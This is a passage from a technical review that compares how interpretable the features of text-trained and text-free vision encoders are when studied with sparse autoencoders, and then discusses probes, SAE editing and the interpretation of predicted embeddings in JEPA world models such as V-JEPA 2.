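| TopK | ImageNet | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| TopK | Caltech | 0.064 | 0.078 | 0.048 |
| Matching pursuit | Birds | 0.348 | 0.275 | 0.282 |
| Matching pursuit | ImageNet | 0.433 | 0.321 | 0.422 |
| Matching pursuit | Caltech | 0.376 | 0.276 | 0.383 |

With the plain ReLU SAE, SigLIP leads DINOv2 on all three collections, though only narrowly on birds. With matching pursuit, the order reverses on all three. Someone who tried only one of these designs could have reported a consistent advantage for either encoder, depending on the design.

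The matching pursuit results deserve more weight because only those codes are sparse, with at most 100 active features per patch. The ReLU SAE had a very weak sparsity penalty, and about half of its 12,288 features were active on a typical patch. The TopK SAE kept 20 per cent, or more than 2,400. If learning without text made features hard to put into words, DINOv2 should have done badly on this test, which consists entirely of words.

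Other differences may have helped DINOv2, however. Its activations had half as many dimensions as SigLIP's, so the same 100 atoms had less to reconstruct. The matching pursuit SAEs explained 98 to 99 per cent of the variance for DINOv2 and 95 to 97 per cent for SigLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues also left out none of DINOv2's matching pursuit features, but had to leave out 81 of SigLIP's 600 because the activations were all zero and gave no correlation.

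### How much the language models matter

The choice of language model affected the score more than the choice between DINOv2 and SigLIP. On one DINOv2 dictionary for birds, average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across six versions of Gemma, while the largest gap between the two encoders in any row of the table is 0.11. The largest Gemma, with 26 billion parameters, scored slightly below one with 12 billion.

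The captions could favour either encoder. Chiaburu and colleagues prompted LLaVA to describe textures, shapes and colours, so the captions suit features for visual patterns better than features for abstract ideas such as "accident", which may help DINOv2. But LLaVA processes images with CLIP's vision encoder, so its captions may leave out details that only a text-free encoder represents.

Selecting the 200 features with the highest average activation may also have affected the results. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in language models, the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than others. If vision dictionaries are similar, the selected features could make the whole dictionary look less interpretable than it is, and this bias could differ between encoders.

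Chiaburu and colleagues also used their small user study to check the score. For each image, they compared how well people and Gemma predicted a feature's activations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Both features came from DINOv2, so the study can't show whether the score works equally well for text-trained and text-free encoders.

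The experiments of Gu and colleagues also show no sign that text-free encoders are at a disadvantage. With one-sentence descriptions, their judge did about as well on the text-free DINOv3 as on SigLIP 2, or up to three points better.

### Why the scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues found that their monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores were unrelated to each other and did not correlate strongly with standard measures such as reconstruction error. They conclude that no single measure can establish whether a vision SAE is interpretable.

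Part of the disagreement may come from the formula. Chiaburu and colleagues used the number of image pairs as the divisor in the monosemanticity score, as in the printed version. This makes the score depend heavily on how often a feature is active. In the example with three photographs, it would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.25. Adding a thousand photographs that don't activate the feature would lower the score almost to zero, even though the photographs that do activate it would be the same.

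Their results fit this explanation. For every encoder and collection, SAEs with more active features have higher monosemanticity scores, with ReLU highest, then TopK, then matching pursuit. For DINOv2 on birds, the scores are 0.050, 0.022 and 0.009. Pach and colleagues instead found that sparser codes score higher. Chiaburu and colleagues also report that DINOv2's own neurons are slightly more monosemantic than its SAE features (0.060 against 0.050), which could have the same cause. The SAE features score higher on autointerpretability, 0.349 to 0.276.

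These monosemanticity scores can't be used to rank the encoders, because each encoder's features were scored using image similarities from a different model. DINOv2's features were scored with the ordinary ViT, the ViT's with SigLIP, and SigLIP's with DINOv2. SigLIP's scores, all below 0.015, may be low simply because two random photographs have a low similarity in DINOv2's embedding space.

A real disagreement between the two scores would still be unsurprising. A feature active on only one breed of dog can have very similar top images, but Gemma may predict it poorly if the captions say "brown fur" for many breeds. A feature for the colour green can have dissimilar top images but be easy to predict from captions.

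### Tests against human annotations

Researchers can avoid both the judge encoder and the language model if people have already recorded what each image shows. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used the 312 annotated attributes of the CUB birds, such as breast pattern, and the object labels of COCO. They treated each feature as either on or off for an image and measured how well it matched each attribute with the F₁ score,

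F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of images activating the feature that have the attribute, and R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the feature.

An attribute may be split across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched small groups. Their method picks the feature that fits the attribute best, removes the images it covers, and repeats the search on the rest, up to a total of three features. The group counts as active if any member is. Suppose two features each cover a different 40 of 100 birds with striped bellies and are active on nothing else. Each has an F₁ of 0.57, but together they reach 0.89. The method does not help if one feature represents stripes and the other bellies, because the group would be active on every striped wing and every plain belly.

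To rule out features that respond to something that merely accompanies an attribute, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. In a second set of images, they removed one kind of object from a COCO scene. They then computed

alignment = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the features for the new attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the old attribute. If the "spotted" features switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs and the "plain" ones switch off in 30 per cent, the alignment is 0.7. In the COCO set, nothing is added, so only Δ_rem counts.

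Klotz and colleagues checked the measures by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score dropped clearly and the alignment fell almost to zero, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over each dictionary, barely changed. An untrained SAE still selects images that lie in roughly the same direction, so the images may resemble one another, but this can't explain the result for random activations. They acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, not whole dictionaries. Two encoders with equal average scores might still differ considerably in how interpretable their features are.

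For CLIP, larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to edits. On the bird data, TopK's match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 atoms, while its alignment with the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. All the dictionaries scored well below a linear classifier trained on CLIP's vectors, so individual features recover only part of the information about the annotated attributes.

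Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries can reduce alignment for both CLIP and DINOv2. They used a large CLIP model and a small DINOv2 model, so a difference in scores between the two would not isolate the effect of captions. The same tests on encoders of equal size would be more informative, but they would still have the limits of any fixed vocabulary.

### What random dictionaries achieve

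A tie between two encoders means little if a random dictionary would score just as well, which is a real danger in language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose atoms or encoding layer were frozen at random values. They replaced the language model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The frozen versions did only modestly worse. A version whose atoms could move slightly from their random starting points closely matched ordinary ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them.

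When a classifier used five features at a time to detect known properties, the frozen versions trailed the trained SAEs by only 3 to 8 per cent. A dictionary can therefore do well at reconstruction and classification even if its atoms reflect little about the network.

The results from vision are more mixed. When Dokme and Vishwanath classified actions in video, frozen random atoms did as well as learned ones. But in DINOv2, hundreds of SAE features matched a WordNet category, while random directions almost never did. Random vectors also produced descriptions no better than chance in Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments. Tests like the last two are better suited to comparing text-trained and text-free encoders, because a large set of arbitrary directions isn't enough to score well on them.

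The comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues lacks a random-dictionary baseline, which would show whether the SAE learned anything that makes its features easier to predict. DINOv2's own neurons scored 0.276 and its SAE features scored 0.349, so a large part of the SAE score may not depend on the dictionary.

### Could CLIP lend its names to DINOv2?

If DINOv2's features are clear but hard to name, a dictionary shared with a text-trained encoder might help. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one sparse code for several vision models at once. Each model j has its own dictionary D_j, and the same code Z has to reconstruct every model's activations:

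Â_j = Z D_j.

A feature then has one atom in each encoder. If its CLIP atom is close to the text vector for "stripes", one could give its DINOv2 atom the same name, without DINOv2 needing any connection to text.

A feature name taken from CLIP would apply to DINOv2 only if the feature means the same thing in both encoders. Suppose the shared code merges CLIP's "accident" feature with DINOv2's "crumpled metal" feature because they are often active on the same photographs. The name "accident" would then be wrong for DINOv2. Researchers could check for this by computing the code from each encoder separately on new images and seeing whether the feature is active on the same ones. The images could include crumpled metal without an accident, such as a crushed drinks can.

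Shared dictionaries also help least with the features that most need names, which are those that only DINOv2 represents. These features have no meaningful atom in CLIP, so they would remain unnamed. Counting them would be useful, but the count would depend on the size of the dictionary and on how strongly training rewards sharing.

### How far the question can be answered

None of these comparisons changes only the captions. A controlled test would train two encoders with the same architecture on the same images, one with captions and one without. Researchers would then fit SAEs to both encoders with equal numbers of atoms and active features, using several SAE designs and seeds, and include random dictionaries as a baseline. One group of people would predict activations from example images, and another from written descriptions. If both groups predicted more accurately for the encoder trained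 with captions, that would suggest captions make features clearer, whereas an improvement only in the group using descriptions would suggest captions make features easier to name.

Without such a test, there is no good evidence that text-free encoders have less interpretable features in general. The results of Chiaburu and colleagues and of Gu and colleagues are evidence against a large disadvantage, even when features are explained in words, but they come mostly from photographs of birds, cars and everyday objects, which people can describe easily. CLIP may well have more features for ideas such as "Brazil" that connect visually dissimilar pictures, but a dictionary without such features can still be interpretable.

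## What follows for joint-embedding predictive models?

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns without captions and predicts vectors, so people have no words or pictures to inspect. It has a vision encoder like those discussed so far and a second network, the predictor, whose output may represent a scene that no camera has recorded.

### How a JEPA learns

V-JEPA 2 is Meta's JEPA for video. Its largest encoder has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of footage. As Assran, Bardes and colleagues explain in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), training starts with a clip y and a copy x from which some patches are missing. The encoder E turns the visible patches into vectors. The predictor P receives these vectors, along with mask tokens Δ that mark the gaps, and predicts an embedding for every missing patch. A second copy of the encoder, Ē, computes the targets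 from the complete clip. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the missing patches.

VideoMAE has to predict even details nobody could foresee, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, whereas a JEPA's encoder can leave such details out of the embedding.

This freedom also makes collapse possible, where the encoder produces the same vector for every patch of every video. The predictor would then always be right and the loss would be zero. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by training only E and P to reduce the loss and setting the weights of Ē to a running average of E's past weights, as DINO does for its teacher. Other JEPAs add a term to the loss instead. In LeWorldModel, a small JEPA for simulated tasks, this term pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, which a constant vector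 can't match.

### Planning without words

To adapt V-JEPA 2 for robot control, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), represents each frame as a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 dimensions. Each action is seven numbers describing changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Given the frames, arm positions and actions so far, the predictor estimates the embedding of the next frame.

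A person sets the goal with a photograph. If z_goal is its embedding and ẑ(a) is the embedding that the model predicts after the actions a, the planner looks for the actions with the lowest cost,

cost(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖₁.

The planner samples hundreds of candidate action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new camera image. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and moved one to a new place in 80 per cent. For the second task, the planner also received two photographs of intermediate steps.

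Yann LeCun, a co-author of this work, is the best-known advocate of JEPAs as an alternative to language models. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes the approach as a bet that predicting embeddings will be more useful than predicting pixels or words. If that bet is right, people will lose one source of evidence about how a system reaches its decisions. A language model can write out intermediate steps that people can read, even if the text is not a faithful account. V-JEPA 2-AC produces a list of movements and a cost, and its intermediate steps consist of about 360,000 numbers per frame.

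### Probes of V-JEPA 2

Most of what researchers know about the inside of V-JEPA 2 comes from probes, not SAEs. To use a probe, researchers choose a quantity in advance, supply its true values, and test whether the activations predict them.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained linear probes on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE v2. One task was to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy rose from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

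Finer measurements used 392 videos of a rolling ball, spanning eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could decode the ball's speed from the first layers, but its direction only from about the depth where the possible and impossible videos separated.

They then blocked attention between nearby patches and moments in the layers where the change happens, to test whether the change depends on that attention. The table shows how much of the variance in direction a probe explains (R²) and the accuracy on two other tasks.

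| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches or 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that local attention supports both kinds of physical judgment. The last row is good evidence of this for direction. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test removes far more than local attention. A clip has only eight time steps, so blocking everything within three steps leaves a patch in the middle of the clip with only one step to attend to.

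### How many directions does a direction need?

Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 spreads information about the direction of motion across many dimensions of its activations, whereas an SAE would be most useful if a single atom represented leftward motion. They trained a probe for direction, removed the part of the activations that it used, trained another on the rest, and continued until the probes failed, which took roughly 40 to 50 probes. They also edited activations at layer 8 so that the probes' output would match a chosen direction, and checked the result with a new probe trained on other videos. Before the edit, the new probe's output was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Editing with one to five probes left an error above 50 degrees, and editing with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

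In the July 2026 version, Joseph and colleagues say that this is orders of magnitude more directions than steering a language model takes. But the count may be too high. Suppose a network adds a variable v to its activation along a single atom, (1, 0), and unrelated noise n of the same variance along (1, 1), so that the activation is (v + n, n). The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and recovers v exactly. Removing that direction leaves a value proportional to v + 2n, which still predicts 20 per cent of the variance in v, so the procedure would find two directions for a variable that has one. A simpler edit would be to add the average difference in activation between videos of leftward and rightward motion. Comparing the two edits would help show how much of the count comes from the method.

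The edit also changes only a probe's output at the edited layer. This result doesn't show that later layers or the predictor would use the new direction.

A second probe study, *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, presented at ICML 2026, used 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. It combined probes with three families of interventions and four matched controls. Probes identified the direction of motion with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7, somewhat earlier than Joseph and colleagues found. The difference may be because choosing among eight directions is easier than estimating an angle. At layer 7, removing the activation directions that carry motion had 43 times the effect of removing random ones. On real videos from Kinetics, the ratio was 5.3.

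The motion information occupied 57 per cent of the encoder's 1,024 dimensions. This is stronger evidence against motion being encoded in a few dedicated neurons than against it being encoded in a few SAE features, because a single feature's direction can have non-zero entries in that many dimensions.

Both studies examined one generation of encoder. According to JEPAwiki's *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026), a successor applies the loss to visible patches as well as missing ones, and to several intermediate layers, so physical information may be spread differently across its layers.

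### Sparse autoencoders on JEPA activations

Very little work applies SAEs to JEPAs. V-JEPA 2 appears to have no dictionary comparable in size to the 32,000-atom one for DINOv2. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* includes I-JEPA, but it expresses image features using SAEs trained on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It reports an average of about eight active features per image for I-JEPA, nine for DINOv2 and five for CLIP. This approach makes features easier to name, but a dictionary learned from text may lack an atom for something that only I-JEPA represents.

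The most direct test of SAE editing is a weekend project by orikabeli, described in a blog post without peer review. It uses LeWorldModel on Push-T, a simulated task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The first SAEs had 768 features, with 64 active at a time, and were trained on 15,000 encoder activations. To measure the effect of each edit, orikabeli trained small networks to predict the positions of the arm and block from the embeddings, then compared the change in the intended quantity with the changes in the others.

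Changing single SAE features did not produce selective edits in any of the tests. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, only two mainly tracked it. The others mainly tracked the block's horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Selective edits also failed with SAEs on patch tokens, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance, and with dictionaries of up to 64 atoms per dimension. By contrast, editing along a direction fitted using known positions moved the arm smoothly and kept the scene coherent.

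No method could move the block without also moving the arm. In the training data, the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so little in the data would lead the encoder to separate the two. Training on videos in which both objects start at random positions might fix this, but a better SAE would not.

The regulariser may also have made it harder for the SAE to recover interpretable features. If u and v are independent variables with the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution, then (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 are also independent and have that distribution. The two pairs are statistically identical, so nothing in the data would lead an SAE to learn the atoms that a person would call "arm" and "block" rather than mixtures of the two. Someone who knows the arm's position can still find its direction, which fits orikabeli's results. This explanation is only partial, because LeWorldModel's regulariser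 acts on the final embedding and the SAEs were trained on earlier layers.

Actions might help resolve the ambiguity. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that, under a particular Gaussian model, a JEPA recovers the underlying variables only up to a rotation. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how actions affect the variables, a JEPA can recover each one separately, up to order and scale (or another invertible distortion of each variable). Intuitively, an action that changes u but not v distinguishes the original pair from the rotated one.

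### Training a JEPA to be sparse

One can train the JEPA itself to produce sparse embeddings, as Sparse CLIP did for image-caption matching, instead of fitting a dictionary afterwards. *SparseJEPA* (2025) added a sparsity penalty intended to make embeddings easier to interpret. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) prevents collapse and produces sparsity with a single regulariser.

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) uses that regulariser for planning. A ReLU at the end of the encoder sets negative values to zero. The regulariser projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares the result with the same projections of a target distribution that has many exact zeros. A collapsed encoder would produce a single value on each projection and incur a large penalty.

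Their motivation is that sparse codes can make prediction simpler. Imagine dividing all possible states of a scene into N cells and giving each cell its own unit, with exactly one unit active. An action then just moves the activity from one unit to another, which a matrix can do. For states with d coordinates between 0 and 1, the error of one prediction is at most

(√d / 2)(L + 1)N^(−1/d),

where L limits how much an action can increase the distance between two states. With d = 2 and L = 1, 400 cells guarantee an error below 0.071, and halving that takes 1,600. With six coordinates, halving the error takes 64 times as many cells. Kuang and colleagues therefore let several units be active at once and give up the guarantee.

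They compared sparse LpWM with dense LeWorldModel on Push-T, using predictors of increasing complexity.

| Predictor | Success rate of the sparse model |
|---|---|
| Linear, current frame only | both models fail |
| Linear, three frames | 11 to 23 points higher |
| The same, plus one non-linear layer | 24 to 57 points higher |
| State-dependent linear map, plus one non-linear layer | 36 to 45 points higher |
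| Transformer with one or six layers | about the same |

Sparsity helps when the predictor is fairly simple. It has no clear benefit or harm with a transformer, the type of predictor that V-JEPA 2 uses.

The sparse embeddings also divide information between which units are active and how strongly they activate. In an environment with several zones, knowing which units were active identified the agent's zone as accurately as the full embedding did, while the strengths of those units were better for determining its exact position. This result concerns the whole set of active units, which can be informative even if no single unit has a clear meaning.

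What the active units represent also depends on how the model is trained. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, changes in the active units initially correlated strongly with the arm's motion (0.87) and weakly with the cube's (0.26). Kuang and colleagues then changed the training to favor shared active units in consecutive frames. The correlation fell to 0.40 for the arm and rose to 0.80 for the cube, while planning success stayed the same. Two models can therefore plan equally well even if a person would interpret their codes differently. As with the temporal losses for video SAEs, the smoother code is partly a result of the training objective.

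### Which tools still work?

As with other vision encoders, researchers can fit an SAE to a JEPA and inspect a feature without language by watching the clips on which it is strongest. Interventions may be easier to evaluate than in DINOv2, because a JEPA for planning has an output in physical units and researchers don't need a classifier with human categories. If a feature seems to represent the distance between gripper and cup, they can change it and check whether V-JEPA 2-AC chooses a different movement, and by how many centimetres it differs.

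Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, built WorldModelLens, an open-source toolkit for such experiments. Some world models have rewards, actions or a decoder that produces images, but I-JEPA has none of these. The toolkit therefore requires only four functions from every model: encoding an observation, advancing the internal state, supplying the starting state and sampling from the encoder's output. Researchers can write probes, SAEs and other analyses once, and the analyses skip whatever a model lacks. Researchers can also replay a recorded sequence with one activation changed and measure how the model's predicted future changes. Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on I-JEPA and list V-JEPA as future work. They present the software as infrastructure that makes the missing experiments easier to run, and they do not report results from those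 experiments.

Naming features is the step that requires another model. A vision-language model can describe the clips that activate a feature most strongly, but its labels have the same contextual bias as those for image encoders. WorldModelLens instead uses a learned linear map from a model's activations to CLIP's features, which people can then search with words. This method can find only what CLIP also represents.

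### Attaching a language model

Assran and colleagues also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model after training. A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's patch vectors into inputs for the language model. The projector first trains on image captions. The system then trains on questions about images and finally on captions and questions about videos, using 88.5 million examples in the largest version.

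In a controlled comparison with 18 million examples, each vision encoder was kept frozen and paired with the same language model. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 over seven video benchmarks, compared with 49.1 for Perception Encoder and 48.1 for SigLIP 2 (both trained with captions), and 45.7 for DINOv2. So an encoder trained without text can capture a lot of information that a language model can put into words. The encoders differed in training data, and only V-JEPA 2 was designed for video, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

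A correct answer from the language model still doesn't show what V-JEPA 2-AC relied on when it selected a movement, because the language model takes no part in planning. The answer could be right that a cup is on the table while the planner selects an action because of a shadow next to the cup.

The attachment can give an incomplete or wrong account of the encoder in several ways. The projector learns to pass on what helps with captions and questions, so it may discard details such as the exact angle of a gripper or a slight slip of an object. If it reads the encoder's final layer, it may also miss some physical information, which Joseph and colleagues found to be strongest in the middle layers. The language model may fill gaps with plausible guesses, as Gemma 3 did when it described a bird in a blank image. If training also adjusts the encoder, the answers describe the changed encoder rather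 than the original, so it is better to keep the encoder frozen.

On a benchmark of nearly identical video pairs, the largest version reached a paired accuracy of only 44.5 per cent. A wrong answer could come from the encoder, the projector or the language model. Labelling features by steering worked for SigLIP but would have the same difficulty here.

Future systems may combine joint-embedding prediction with language. *ThinkJEPA* uses a vision-language model to guide a JEPA's predictions over longer periods. This design could give people some text to read, though the predictions might follow it only loosely.

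### What can show the meaning of a predicted embedding?

A predicted embedding is harder to interpret than an encoded image because there may be no corresponding image to look at. The planner evaluates thousands of possible movements but carries out only one, so no camera records the results of the others.

Researchers could look for real clips whose embeddings are closest to the prediction. This works if the prediction resembles the embedding of a possible scene, but the loss doesn't guarantee that. Suppose three futures are equally likely and have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The prediction with the lowest expected L1 loss is (0, 0, 0), with an average error of 1, compared with 1.33 for any of the three. It is equally far from all three, so the nearest clip would show one definite outcome even though the model hadn't predicted any of them.

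An SAE fitted to real embeddings could fail in the same way on predicted ones. One precaution is to compare its reconstruction error on predicted and real embeddings. Another is to start with recorded videos, where the true next frame exists, and check whether a feature is active in both the predicted and the actual embedding. A feature that often passes this test is more credible when it appears in a prediction about an action nobody took.

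A decoder trained after a JEPA can turn its predictions into pictures, as Assran and colleagues and orikabeli both did. The pictures are easy to judge, but the JEPA may have discarded much of the visible detail, which the decoder then has to blur or invent. Images reconstructed from edited DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 activations often failed to show the intended change, even though the original activations came from real photographs.

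Measured variables avoid this problem. In a simulator, researchers can carry out the action whose result the model predicted and compare the block's true position with the position a probe decodes from that prediction. *Time-JEPA* (2026) provides a toolkit that decodes the current physical state from video models, predicts it at several future times and reconstructs the motion. The paper also trains a model on speeds, joint positions, forces and other physical measurements aligned in time with the video. Such evidence is precise but covers only the variables researchers recorded.

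Prediction error is a cruder check, because a large error shows that something unexpected happened but not what it was. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) used prediction error to test whether the original V-JEPA could pick the physically plausible video from a pair. The model did so 98 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 62 per cent on another.

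### The case that interpretability carries over

The encoder of V-JEPA 2 is a vision transformer, so SAEs can be applied to it as they are to DINOv2. SAEs have already found clear features in image encoders trained without captions. The predictor's output lies in the same space as the encoder's, so one dictionary can describe the present, the predicted future and the goal. Researchers could then find, for example, that two plans differ mainly in a feature for contact between gripper and cup, and change that feature to see whether the preferred plan changes.

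Planning also makes part of the decision explicit. People may have to infer a language model's goal, but V-JEPA 2-AC receives its goal as a photograph. It scores each plan by its distance from that goal, summed over image patches. Mapping the distance for each patch would show which parts of the scene a plan leaves furthest from the goal, without anyone having to name features.

Models that predict the results of actions allow controlled experiments that photographs do not. Researchers can start from one frame, have the model predict the result of moving left, moving right and staying still, and see which features differ. If a feature for "cup in the gripper" appears only after a closing movement, and the real robot then holds the cup, that is stronger evidence of the feature's meaning than a set of similar pictures would be.

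### The case that it does not

SAEs may be worst at handling the properties that matter most for planning, because position, angle and velocity vary continuously instead of being present or absent, as objects and textures can be. Even if the count of 40 to 50 probes is inflated, the neurons that respond to motion in V-JEPA 2 cover a full circle of directions. An SAE may divide that circle into arbitrary pieces that differ with every seed. The one direct attempt at SAE editing, on a 15-million-parameter model of a two-dimensional world, failed, while editing along a simple direction fitted to known positions succeeded. Researchers can use probes instead, but only to find properties they already suspect are there.

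A dictionary for embeddings also leaves out the computation between them. It might show that the model predicts a cup will fall, but not which property of the scene led to that prediction. In LeWorldModel, the encoder receives one frame at a time, so information about velocity first appears inside the predictor, and a study of the encoder alone would miss it.

Planning also makes errors of interpretation more likely. At each planning step, V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds and favoured those whose predicted outcomes were closest to the goal. This search can select a prediction that is close to the goal only because the predictor is wrong. A decoder or SAE may then show a cup in place, since it describes the same mistaken embedding. Agreement between the decoded picture, the SAE features and the distance to the goal would not rule out this error, because all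 three depend on the same prediction.

For appearance, the first case is more convincing because it rests on dictionaries that already work for similar encoders. For motion and predicted outcomes, the second case has better support so far, although much of that support comes from synthetic balls and one small model. Training an SAE on the V-JEPA 2-AC predictor and testing whether edits to the SAE's features change the robot's chosen movement as intended would help assess both cases.
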